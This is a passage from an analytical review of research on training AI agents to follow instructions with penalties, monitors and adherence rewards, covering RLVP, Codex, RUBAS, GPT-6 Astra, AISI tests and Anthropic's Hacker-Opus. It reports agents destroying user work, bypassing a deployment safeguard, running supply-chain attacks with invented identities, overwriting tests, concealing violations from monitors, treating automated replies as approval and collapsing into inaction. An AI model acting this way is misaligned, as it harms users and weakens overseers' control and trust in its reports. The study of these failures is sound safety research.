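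Li and Shi tested this case with an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-smith, a collection of software bugs that the model could almost never fix. With the outcome reward alone, the agent took about 1.5 productive actions per episode (one attempt at a task) throughout training. With the path scores added, it took 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, and it ran tests far more often. It also repeated failed commands less and made fewer untested edits, but it still fixed no bugs.

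The credits reward productive edits and test runs, so Li and Shi concede that part of the increase results directly from the scoring. They regard the fall in bad habits as independent evidence because the credits don't cover those habits, but the penalties do, so the fall results just as directly from the scoring. The experiment shows that the path scores can train behaviour when the outcome reward can't, but not that the new behaviour makes the agent better at fixing bugs.

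Developers could also create variance by rewarding partial progress, such as the share of hidden tests that pass. Li and Shi argue that penalties are more dependable because a weak agent constantly makes mistakes but rarely makes partial progress. In 156 rollouts by a 30-billion-parameter model on a different set of software bugs, chosen because partial progress was possible, none passed a hidden test, so a progress reward would have been zero every time. Rewarding progress did help in theorem proving, where a program can confirm each step of a proof. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success in an average of 4.4 rounds of training, compared with 7.0 for the outcome reward alone.

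A path score can't help with behaviour that never occurs. In one test, an agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The model never read the access file, even when the prompt stated the rule, so the credit for reading it never applied. Every method that used only rewards ended with no successes. After Li and Shi added one demonstration, the agent succeeded on every test task. The earlier example of the reverted edits has the same problem.

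### What the penalty achieved

Li and Shi first trained agents on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. The rules were to verify a precondition before acting, to read a file before changing it, and not to repeat a request that someone had just refused. Agents trained only on outcomes broke the rules almost constantly, as described earlier. Agents trained with the full method followed the rules in almost every episode, still solved most tasks, and took about as many actions as before. The pattern held for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

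The tougher test used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks by typing real commands into a computer. The rule engine flagged destructive commands, such as deleting a directory tree or dropping a database. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs with Qwen3-4B.

| Measure | Outcome reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.122 ± 0.076 | 0.097 ± 0.060 |
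| Violations per episode | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

With the penalty, violations fell by a factor of 5.6, and every run had fewer than any run without it. The agent also did more, so it didn't avoid violations by becoming passive. It committed nearly one violation for every productive action without the penalty and about one for every 20 with it.

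Li and Shi's claim that the success rates are equal is the weakest part of the result, because the model rarely solved a task under either reward. The rates differed by 0.025, which is small compared with the variation between runs, but with five runs this noisy, Li and Shi could not have detected a loss of half the successes. The experiment shows that the penalty reduces harm, but not whether it makes a capable agent succeed less often.

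### The inaction trap

If an agent is penalized but gets no reward for completing the task, its best strategy is to stop acting. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. They demonstrated it by training a 30-billion-parameter theorem-proving model with only a penalty for each step that produced an error. Success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, since a model that attempts no steps makes no errors.

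They also tried combining the penalty for errored proof steps with a credit for progress. Two of the three runs collapsed and the third reached perfect success. Three other signals, which gave only credits, kept the model working in every run. An errored proof step isn't a broken instruction, so the experiment is better evidence of what a lone penalty can do to an agent than of how to enforce a user's rules.

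From these experiments, Li and Shi draw four rules for designing a penalty:

1. Penalize specific actions that a program can recognize, never a lack of progress. A penalty for unproductive steps is cheapest to avoid by taking no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and use the penalty only to shape how the agent acts.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant alternative, so that the agent has something to move towards.
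4. Make sure that the agent sometimes produces the compliant behaviour, with demonstrations if necessary, and that it can't earn the credit by a trick.

On held-out tasks, adding the penalty without the credits and demonstrations did not reliably produce agents that both completed the tasks and followed instructions. Only the full method did so consistently over five runs.

Another experiment suggests that even the outcome reward may not prevent the trap. The τ-bench benchmark simulates customer service, and its airline tasks require an agent to apply a refund and booking policy. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B on these tasks with generic rules, such as asking for confirmation before making a change. Within a few rounds of training, the agent stopped making changes at all.

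As shown earlier, a large enough penalty makes doing nothing the better choice, and when success is rare, even a modest penalty can. An agent trained only on outcomes averaged a reward of about 0.09 on these tasks at the start of training. Suppose an agent that tries to help breaks a confirmation rule in half of its attempts and loses 0.2 for each violation (both figures are invented). Its average reward falls to −0.01, which is less than the 0 it would get for doing nothing.

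Li and Shi then replaced the generic rules with rules taken from the airline's policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it or refusing to modify a basic-economy ticket. They also stopped the penalties earlier in training. The agent no longer collapsed, but it did no better than an agent trained on outcomes alone. Over 20 rounds, the average reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome reward and from 0.10 to 0.35 with rules about which changes the policy allows. Li and Shi explain that such rules can show whether a change is permitted, but not which permitted change the customer wants.

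### How far the RLVP results go

Li works at Pine AI, which sells an agent that makes phone calls and deals with customer service for its users. The company therefore has a commercial interest in such training methods, and it also knows which rules these agents break. None of the experiments involved live calls. Li and Shi expect the same mechanism to work on live calls, but they don't expect the same numbers.

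According to the paper's acknowledgements, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8 did the planning, coding, experiments and writing, while Li and Shi directed and reviewed it. This doesn't make the results wrong, but independent replication would be valuable. The paper also has small inconsistencies, such as a chart whose title lists three runs per setting and whose caption lists five.

A person also wrote most of the rules by hand, which limits the method to violations someone has anticipated. In one set of file-editing tasks, Li and Shi replaced the handwritten rules with three general ones, based on whether each tool observes, changes or checks something, and the agent learned almost as efficiently. But this works only when the tools are clearly labeled, and it was general rules that failed on the airline tasks.

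Li and Shi tested whether a language model could replace the rule engine by having a 1.7-billion-parameter model judge its own behaviour in a customer-service task and using its judgments as penalties. It caught every violation that the rule engine caught, and about 94% of the violations it flagged were real. But when trained on these penalties, the agent averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never completed the task, compared with 0.38 violations and a success rate of 0.33 under the rule engine. Li and Shi attribute the failure to the false flags. Even the rule engine's result is uncertain, because a mean of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47 is what three runs produce when one succeeds completely and two fail completely.

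The larger gap is that Li and Shi's experiments mostly test rules that really are neutral, although their label "outcome-neutral" also covers rules that an agent can gain by breaking. In the simulated tasks, agents solved the problem whether or not they followed the rules, and deleting a database is seldom the quickest way to finish a TerminalBench task. If following a rule lowers the chance of success, the penalty has to exceed the thresholds worked out earlier, and none of these experiments measured whether it did.

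Gradually reducing the penalties to zero at the end of training raises the same problem. If breaking a rule raises the success rate, further training on the outcome reward alone would again favour breaking it. This doesn't apply to neutral rules, which the agent can follow or break without affecting its success rate.

### Training Codex not to revert users' edits

OpenAI has used an adherence reward of this kind on its coding agents. Its Codex models tended to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made while they were working. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), which was released with the model and describes its safety tests, reports training meant to address this. During reinforcement learning, another model played the user and made edits that conflicted with the agent's work. The agent received a reward if it had not reverted them by the end of the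 rollout. OpenAI described the same training for GPT-5.2-Codex in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025), and again in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

The simulated user matters because a reward for leaving the user's edits alone has no effect if no rollout contains any. An ordinary software benchmark gives the agent a repository that nobody else is editing, so reverting files is harmless and may be a good way to recover from a failed attempt. Codex's sandbox doesn't protect the user's edits either. By default it blocks network access and changes outside the user's project, but the edits are inside the project, where the agent needs permission to write.

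OpenAI also built an evaluation that measures whether a model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) added a harder test with long rollouts, in which the agent must undo its own changes while leaving the user's intact. The table combines the published scores. The GPT-5.5 figures are second-hand, taken from bayesiansapien's (2026) summary of an analysis of that model's system card.

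| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Reverts its own work perfectly | Preserves the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The first column rises from 0.66 to 0.90 over seven models, which is what the reward was meant to achieve. But OpenAI never published a comparison between two versions of one model that differ only in this training. The largest jump, from 0.76 to 0.88, came between two models for which OpenAI described the reward in the same words in their cards. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line tool telling the model to settle conflicting edits with the user before proceeding. OpenAI doesn't state whether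 the evaluation included those instructions. The instructions could explain part of the gain, as could longer training or a more capable model.

The remaining failures matter because lost work may be impossible to recover. The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, welcomed the progress but noted that a model scoring 0.88 still fails to avoid destructive actions 12% of the time.

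GPT-5.3-Codex did better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the original evaluation but worse on both measures of the harder one. It had apparently learned to leave a user's edits alone when they conflicted with its own work, but it still destroyed them when it had to clean up after itself. Both evaluations require the agent to protect the user's work, but the harder one also requires it to remember which changes were its own over a long session.

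GPT-5.3-Codex scored close to 0 both on reverting its own work and on preserving the user's. It seems to have undone changes without keeping track of whose they were. It had not simply learned never to revert anything, because then it would have scored near 1 on preserving the user's work.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.4 on this task, rewarding it for reverting its own changes after long rollouts while protecting simulated user work. Its score for preserving the user's work rose to 0.53. GPT-5.5 improved mainly at reverting its own changes perfectly. This resembles the results on IFEval and IFBench, where models improved most on the kinds of constraints they had trained on, except that here the training did not transfer between two versions of the same rule.

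These tests also cover a standing rule more than an instruction. OpenAI rewarded the model for preserving edits whether or not the simulated user asked for this, and the 2026 card calls the user's work "implicit". A model could learn to preserve edits without reading any instruction. The scores don't show whether the model would obey an unusual request, such as leaving one file untouched, or whether it would discard the user's edits when the user wanted that. OpenAI also hasn't published how large the reward was, how it was combined with the reward for working code, or whether the training made the models less successful at their tasks.

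When a model operates a computer, it may need the user's approval before certain actions. Earlier OpenAI models learned one fixed policy for this, but OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to follow a policy that the developer supplies in a message, alongside OpenAI's own rules for high-risk actions. GPT-5.4 scored 1.00 on confirming financial transactions, 1.00 on confirming high-stakes messages, and 0.94 on general confirmations. GPT-5.2 Thinking had the same scores, so the change let developers set the policy but didn't improve compliance. OpenAI's published table doesn't separate the results by policy, so it's unclear how well GPT-5.4 follows a policy it didn't see in training.

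### Scoring agent safety with a rubric

OpenAI's reward covers one rule, and RLVP uses a short list. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) wrote a separate checklist for each task. The checklists cover whether the agent used its tools safely, gave them suitable inputs, ended with a safe reply, and helped the user. Each of these four parts contains yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the agent called a required tool or followed a required order of steps. Programs check all the criteria except whether the reply is a refusal, which a judge model decides.

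For each part *i*, the score *r<sub>i</sub>* is the weighted share of criteria met, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The reward for a finished rollout is the weighted average

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With equal weights, a rollout that meets every criterion in three parts and none in the fourth scores (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. An agent can therefore earn a good reward after choosing its tools unsafely if it does everything else well. Loye and colleagues limit this by marking some criteria as strict. Breaking a strict criterion gives the whole part a penalty score, though the other three parts can still offset this penalty. The reward also applies to the whole rollout, so GRPO doesn't single out the action that lowered it.

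Two further penalties close loopholes. A rollout loses 0.6 if its final reply comes without any reasoning, because the agent could otherwise skip reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria. A rollout that runs out of room before finishing gets −0.5 and no rubric score. A finished rollout that fails every criterion scores −1, so this penalty could create a small loophole in which an agent likely to do very badly loses less by never finishing.

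GPT-5.1 wrote the 2,353 training tasks, of which 2,000 involved harmful requests, 235 ambiguous ones and 118 harmless ones. Loye and colleagues compared the rubric with simpler rewards and with training by imitation. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. Average risk combines four safety benchmarks, and lower is better. The last column measures whether the model can still call tools correctly on ordinary requests.

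| Training | Average risk | Correct tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| Imitating safe examples | 39.1% | 57.6% |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 37.6% | 60.7% |
| Reward from a safety model | 26.0% | 79.2% |
| Reward from three simple rules | 24.2% | 80.8% |
| Rubric | 15.9% | 79.5% |

The three simple rules reward refusing harmful requests without calling any tool, calling only safe tools on ambiguous requests, and calling some tool on harmless ones. They achieved over three quarters of the rubric's reduction in risk. With Qwen3-14B, average risk was similar under the two methods, at 26.4% for the simple rules and 24.8% for the rubric. The rubric was clearly better on GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with a different architecture, where it lowered average risk from 37.1% to 28.2%. The simple rules left that model repeating itself or unable to call tools in all three attempts.

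Loye and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with one part of the rubric removed at a time. Removing the part on safe replies lowered the safety score (100% minus the average risk) from 84.1% to 72.1%. Removing the part on tool use lowered it to 78.4%. Removing the part on inputs raised it to 90.3%, but the share of correct tool calls fell from 79.5% to 75.7%. This resembles a mild form of the inaction trap, since an agent that does less with its tools can look safer. Removing the part on helpfulness also slightly lowered tool accuracy and slightly raised the safety score.

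The rubric mostly protects against harmful requests and attacks, which is different from following a user's wishes. In one of the paper's examples, which is closer to the latter, a user asked the agent to "clear unnecessary files". Most of the other trained models deleted files at once, although the loss could have been permanent. The model trained on the rubric asked for confirmation first. OpenAI's cards also warn that a vague instruction to tidy up can lead an agent to run a command that destroys work.

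## Do these rewards hold when breaking an instruction would earn more?

An adherence reward can hold even when breaking the instruction would earn more, if the verifier catches every violation and the conflict comes up in training. In the length-limit experiment by Liu and colleagues, models learned to stay within 4,000 tokens although longer reasoning would have solved more competition problems. A program can count tokens perfectly, and the limit applied to every training problem. Training an agent to keep out of certain computer systems is harder because the verifier may miss violations, the tempting shortcut may never have come up in training, and sometimes only the forbidden route earns any reward.

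No published experiment appears to compare two copies of a frontier agent that differ only in whether training rewarded them for following instructions when breaking those instructions would earn more task reward. The available evidence comes from developers' reports on finished models, outside tests of those models, and experiments on what models learn from flawed task rewards.

### What OpenAI reports about staying in scope

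OpenAI's training against reverting users' edits covered one kind of conflict, and a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, overstepped in other ways. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more than GPT-5.5 did, sometimes by taking actions the user had not asked for, though the absolute rates stayed low. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, concluded from the card that Sol had "an overeager willingness to blow past user restrictions". It is unclear whether Sol was trained not to revert users' edits. If it was, that training did not stop it from overstepping in other ways.

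OpenAI reports much better results for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. When faced with a difficult or impossible task, Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the test. It uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI planted a second flag in the test infrastructure, where it was easier to reach but out of bounds. Astra solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs, so a model that sticks to the assigned problem has almost no chance of success. The system card reports that Sol attacked the planted target 55.4% of the time at maximum reasoning effort, slightly higher than the launch post's figure.

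The table shows this result alongside others from the card. The first three rows come from tests at maximum reasoning effort, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI ran the office tasks with and without its default policy on when to ask the user.

| Situation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| A second model blocks a command, and the agent tries to get round the block | 5% | 0% |
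| The environment denies access or gives a warning, and the agent looks for another way | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking task has an easier, forbidden target nearby | 55.4% | 0% |
| Office tasks with a safe route to completion, any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same office tasks, with a policy on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The second row shows most clearly that the problem remains. Astra still tried to get past the obstacle blocking its task in about one run in five, although most of these situations had low stakes. In the office tasks, a written policy cut Sol's rate of harmful outcomes by more than half, so part of its overreach came from a lack of clear rules about when it needed approval.

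OpenAI built no honeypot environments to train Astra for this test. Astra's training does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, and OpenAI built the tests in the first two rows after training had finished. The results therefore suggest that restraint carried over to new situations. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits changes at many stages, from the mix of pre-training data to the grading of rollouts in reinforcement learning. OpenAI also trained Astra on worked examples of applying its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. None of its reports isolates the effect of the penalties or of a reward for following explicit instructions.

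Astra may also have behaved better in the honeypot test because it suspected it was being tested. OpenAI found that Astra often speculated in its reasoning about how the run would be graded, and most of this speculation seemed to be about whether the task was deliberately impossible. OpenAI also calls the result limited evidence about other tasks, because the test has only two planted targets.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the results of each command. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's rollouts for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one of Astra's cases, a user asked for emergency changes to go live directly from an unreviewed branch of the code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra couldn't do as asked without bypassing it. Astra rewrote the deployment script to add an exception and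 then tried to deploy.

### What the UK's tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, got much less reassuring results. It placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes went outside the exercise and carried out supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people install. To get its code accepted, it invented identities and built trust with harmless contributions.

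The system card includes AISI's pre-release findings. Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when the prompt did not mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the prompt excluded the internet more explicitly. The explicit instruction reduced the rate even though obeying it closed off a possible route to success. This is probably the most direct evidence that a frontier model can follow a constraint that makes its task harder, but it comes from the finished model and doesn't show which part of its training was responsible.

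AISI published its own report on 28 September. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate doesn't match the 60 of 499 in OpenAI's card, probably because AISI counted runs differently or changed the test, so the two sets of numbers can't be combined. After AISI rewrote the instructions to put only the listed local systems in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

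The two models ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's honeypot test. Skill may be part of the reason, since a weaker model could attempt such an attack and fail. But AISI also reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned activity in general more often than Sol did.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. OpenAI trains Astra to follow a policy on when to pause for the user's consent, but in these runs Astra did not always wait for a person to answer.

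AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks, and another model simulated every system Astra interacted with. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the results are weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems. AISI regards this as the main limitation.

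An earlier AISI exercise did give agents live internet access so they could download tools. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems that were out of scope. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events of concern, of which two involved Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models. OpenAI's account does not include a rate to compare with the simulated runs.

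OpenAI then suspended the launch of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covers only how well the model attacked a simulated company network, which was its assigned task.

### Tasks that only cheating can solve

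Some task rewards teach models to cheat, and an adherence reward has to counteract that. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies training environments where a model can cheat, and those it can solve only by cheating, as disproportionately large causes of misbehaviour.

In the earlier calculations, *p* was an obedient model's chance of success. In an environment that only cheating can solve, *p* is 0. Suppose one of eight rollouts on such a task passes by using a forbidden shortcut. The table gives that rollout's advantage under GRPO when advantages are divided by the standard deviation.

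| Reward scheme | Reward for the cheating rollout | Reward for the other seven | Advantage of the cheating rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1 | 0 | +2.65 |
| Gate, violation caught | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1, violation caught | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 2, violation caught | −1 | 0 | −2.65 |
| Penalty of 2, violation missed | 1 | 0 | +2.65 |

With the task reward alone, training strongly reinforces the shortcut. The seven honest rollouts each get an advantage of −0.38, including any that correctly reported that the task was impossible. Of the other schemes, only the penalty of 2 discourages the shortcut. If the verifier catches only half the violations, the results in the last two rows cancel out on average.

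Developers could also give a small reward for stopping and reporting the obstacle. Honest rollouts would then earn something, but a model might give up on any task where its chance of success was lower than that reward. Fixing or removing the environment avoids this problem. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that every challenge has a solution before they run it, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do it.

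In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt them. It flagged over 10% of the environments in its training mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration, so the share that rewarded cheating was lower. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

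In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable, to find out what such environments do to a model. They call the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

Researchers tested Hacker-Opus in simulations based on real incidents. In one, the prompt gave the model access to the real internet but put every target outside the exercise out of scope. Hacker-Opus attacked third-party systems anyway, even after describing them as real. In another, it stole credentials, moved through a computing cluster and tried to take over the program that graded it. A third simulation included notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus read the notes and attacked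 the site to get the answer key.

Before this training, the model never made an unauthorized attack. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. These comparisons make reward hacking a plausible cause. But Hacker-Opus also had more reinforcement learning than its starting version. A matching run on repaired versions of the 80 environments would separate the effect of the loopholes from that of the extra training, and Anthropic's announcement does not describe one. The simulations also relied on another model to play every outside system.

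In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside systems during four cybersecurity exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. In a later assessment, Anthropic recreated one of the incidents as an exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, which again makes *p* zero. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the original incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%, and only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was.

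Anthropic could not trace the behaviour to a single cause. The assessment concentrates on biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Examples appeared in the training records but did not become more frequent during training, which suggests that the environments did not reward it directly. Adding more alignment environments (tasks that train good conduct) reduced biased reasoning on a test that the model had not trained on. Anthropic also found that such environments can substantially reduce reward hacking. Both results favour adding rewards for good conduct, though neither measures whether a model obeys a particular user's instruction.

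### Penalties triggered by a monitor

Developers can't always find and fix every loophole, so they may use a monitor to detect cheating during training and subtract a penalty from the reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small model, using GRPO and ten runs per setting.

In Wong and colleagues' main environment, the model solves programming problems. It earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, but it can also pass by overwriting the function that runs the tests. Without a monitor, the model learned to do this in every run on the standard set of problems. They then added two kinds of monitor. One was a much larger judge model, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

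Neither the judge nor the probe worked well as a simple penalty. Most runs still learned to cheat, and the models' honest performance ended only slightly above its starting level with the judge and slightly below it with the probe.

To see how much the monitors' accuracy contributed to this, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that gave the wrong verdict on a fixed share of answers, chosen at random. They calculate that with a 90% accurate monitor, cheating earns about 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, given that the model solves about 35% of the problems. The other rows below use the same calculation, with a penalty of 3 for each answer the monitor flags.

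| Monitor accuracy | Average reward for overwriting the tests | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.25 |

Honest attempts earn more reward than dishonest ones once the monitor is about 83% accurate. At 70% accuracy, the penalty should fail, partly because it also falls on three in ten honest attempts. Yet the simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had scored the same or higher before training.

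The difference is that random errors have no pattern for a model to learn. A penalty can teach a model to conceal violations as well as to avoid them. In three of the runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training, while the accuracy of three other judges not used in the reward fell by 30% to 34%. A verifier's detection rate before training may therefore be a poor guide to its rate at the end. The penalty threshold worked out earlier assumes this rate is fixed, so it is too optimistic for this kind of monitor.

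Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating, and heavier ones suppressed it more often. But when the penalty was twice the reward for a correct answer and grew with the monitor's suspicion, 40% of the runs ended up giving only wrong answers. Discarding flagged rollouts instead of penalizing them kept the model's internal activity from shifting away from the probe, but some runs still learned to cheat in ways the probe had never recognized.

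Easier problems also reduced cheating. On a set where the model initially solved 49% of the problems instead of 20%, only 60% of unmonitored runs learned to cheat, and those that did learned later. This fits the calculation above, because a higher chance of honest success narrows the gap that the penalty has to close.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other environments. One rewarded medical answers that agreed with a patient's mistaken guess, and the other rewarded biographies with many facts, true or not. With a stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging answers and easier problems, cheating fell by 23 percentage points in the medical environment and by 86 points in the biographies. The probe reduced cheating nearly as much on the medical answers, but by only 9 points on the biographies.

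Across all the experiments, no method removed the cheating completely without reducing performance. The study used one 4-billion-parameter model, which wrote no reasoning before its answers, and loopholes that the researchers could label exactly. It also concerns exploits of a flawed reward, so it provides little evidence about how a model treats an explicit ban from a user. But the mechanism would be the same for an adherence penalty that relies on a judge.

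Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion for its own training. After the July incidents, it added a classifier to detect breakout attempts in its higher-risk training environments, and modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

### Rewarding the model for admitting a violation

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed a different use for a second reward. After the model answers, they ask it for a confession, an account of whether it followed its instructions. They reward the model for confessing honestly and keep this reward separate from the one for the answer.

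If admitting a violation lowered the reward for the answer, a model that had cheated would do better by denying it. With separate rewards, the model can keep the reward it gained by cheating and earn another for confessing honestly, so the confession reward doesn't give the model a higher reward for following instructions than for cheating. Suppose a correct answer and an honest confession each earn 1. A model that cheats successfully and admits it receives 2, the same as a model that solves the task properly and truthfully reports no violation. Confessions could tell developers and users about a broken instruction, but something else has to discourage the model from breaking it.

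Assigning the reward also requires a way to establish what the agent did. A grader with the full record of the agent's actions may recognize a false confession, but if it misses a violation, it may reward the agent for denying it.

Evidence from other laboratories suggests that models don't reliably report honestly unless they are trained to. In its cybersecurity evaluations, AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted to cheat, and that the models did not reliably report it when asked. But a reward for honesty can be gamed. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, partly because the model had learned to earn such a reward by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to its answers. A confession reward could fail in the same way if the grader gave credit for a long list of possible faults without checking them.

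### Does the model obey, or obey where someone checks?

The evidence supports two explanations of what penalties for broken instructions teach. The first is that the reward works if developers apply it where the conflict occurs. A model that often meets obstacles in training, and loses reward each time it forces its way past one, learns to stop at obstacles in general. Astra's results on tests that OpenAI built after training and Anthropic's findings on alignment environments both fit this explanation. AISI's result with the more explicit scope also fits, because a clear instruction removed nearly all of the attacks.

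The other is that the model learns where violations lower its reward and keeps committing them elsewhere. OpenAI's alignment blog uses the term reward-seeking for a model that forms an idea of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model would follow instructions whenever a violation seemed likely to count against it. Hacker-Opus shows that training can produce something close to this. It misbehaved in simulations where breaking the rules would raise its score, but Qi and colleagues report that it appeared aligned in evaluations with no clear grader or no rewarding way to misbehave. They found it very hard to tell from ordinary evaluations that anything was wrong with it.

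Good scores on a developer's own tests are consistent with both explanations, particularly if the model can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, ran tests for the Astra card and found that the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

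One OpenAI result points the other way. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol after OpenAI excluded every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. But this check misses any suspicion of being tested that a model doesn't write down. The same card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain evidence of its own misbehaviour, and that Astra's control over what it writes there increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct reward pressure on the written reasoning, and it is still investigating the cause.
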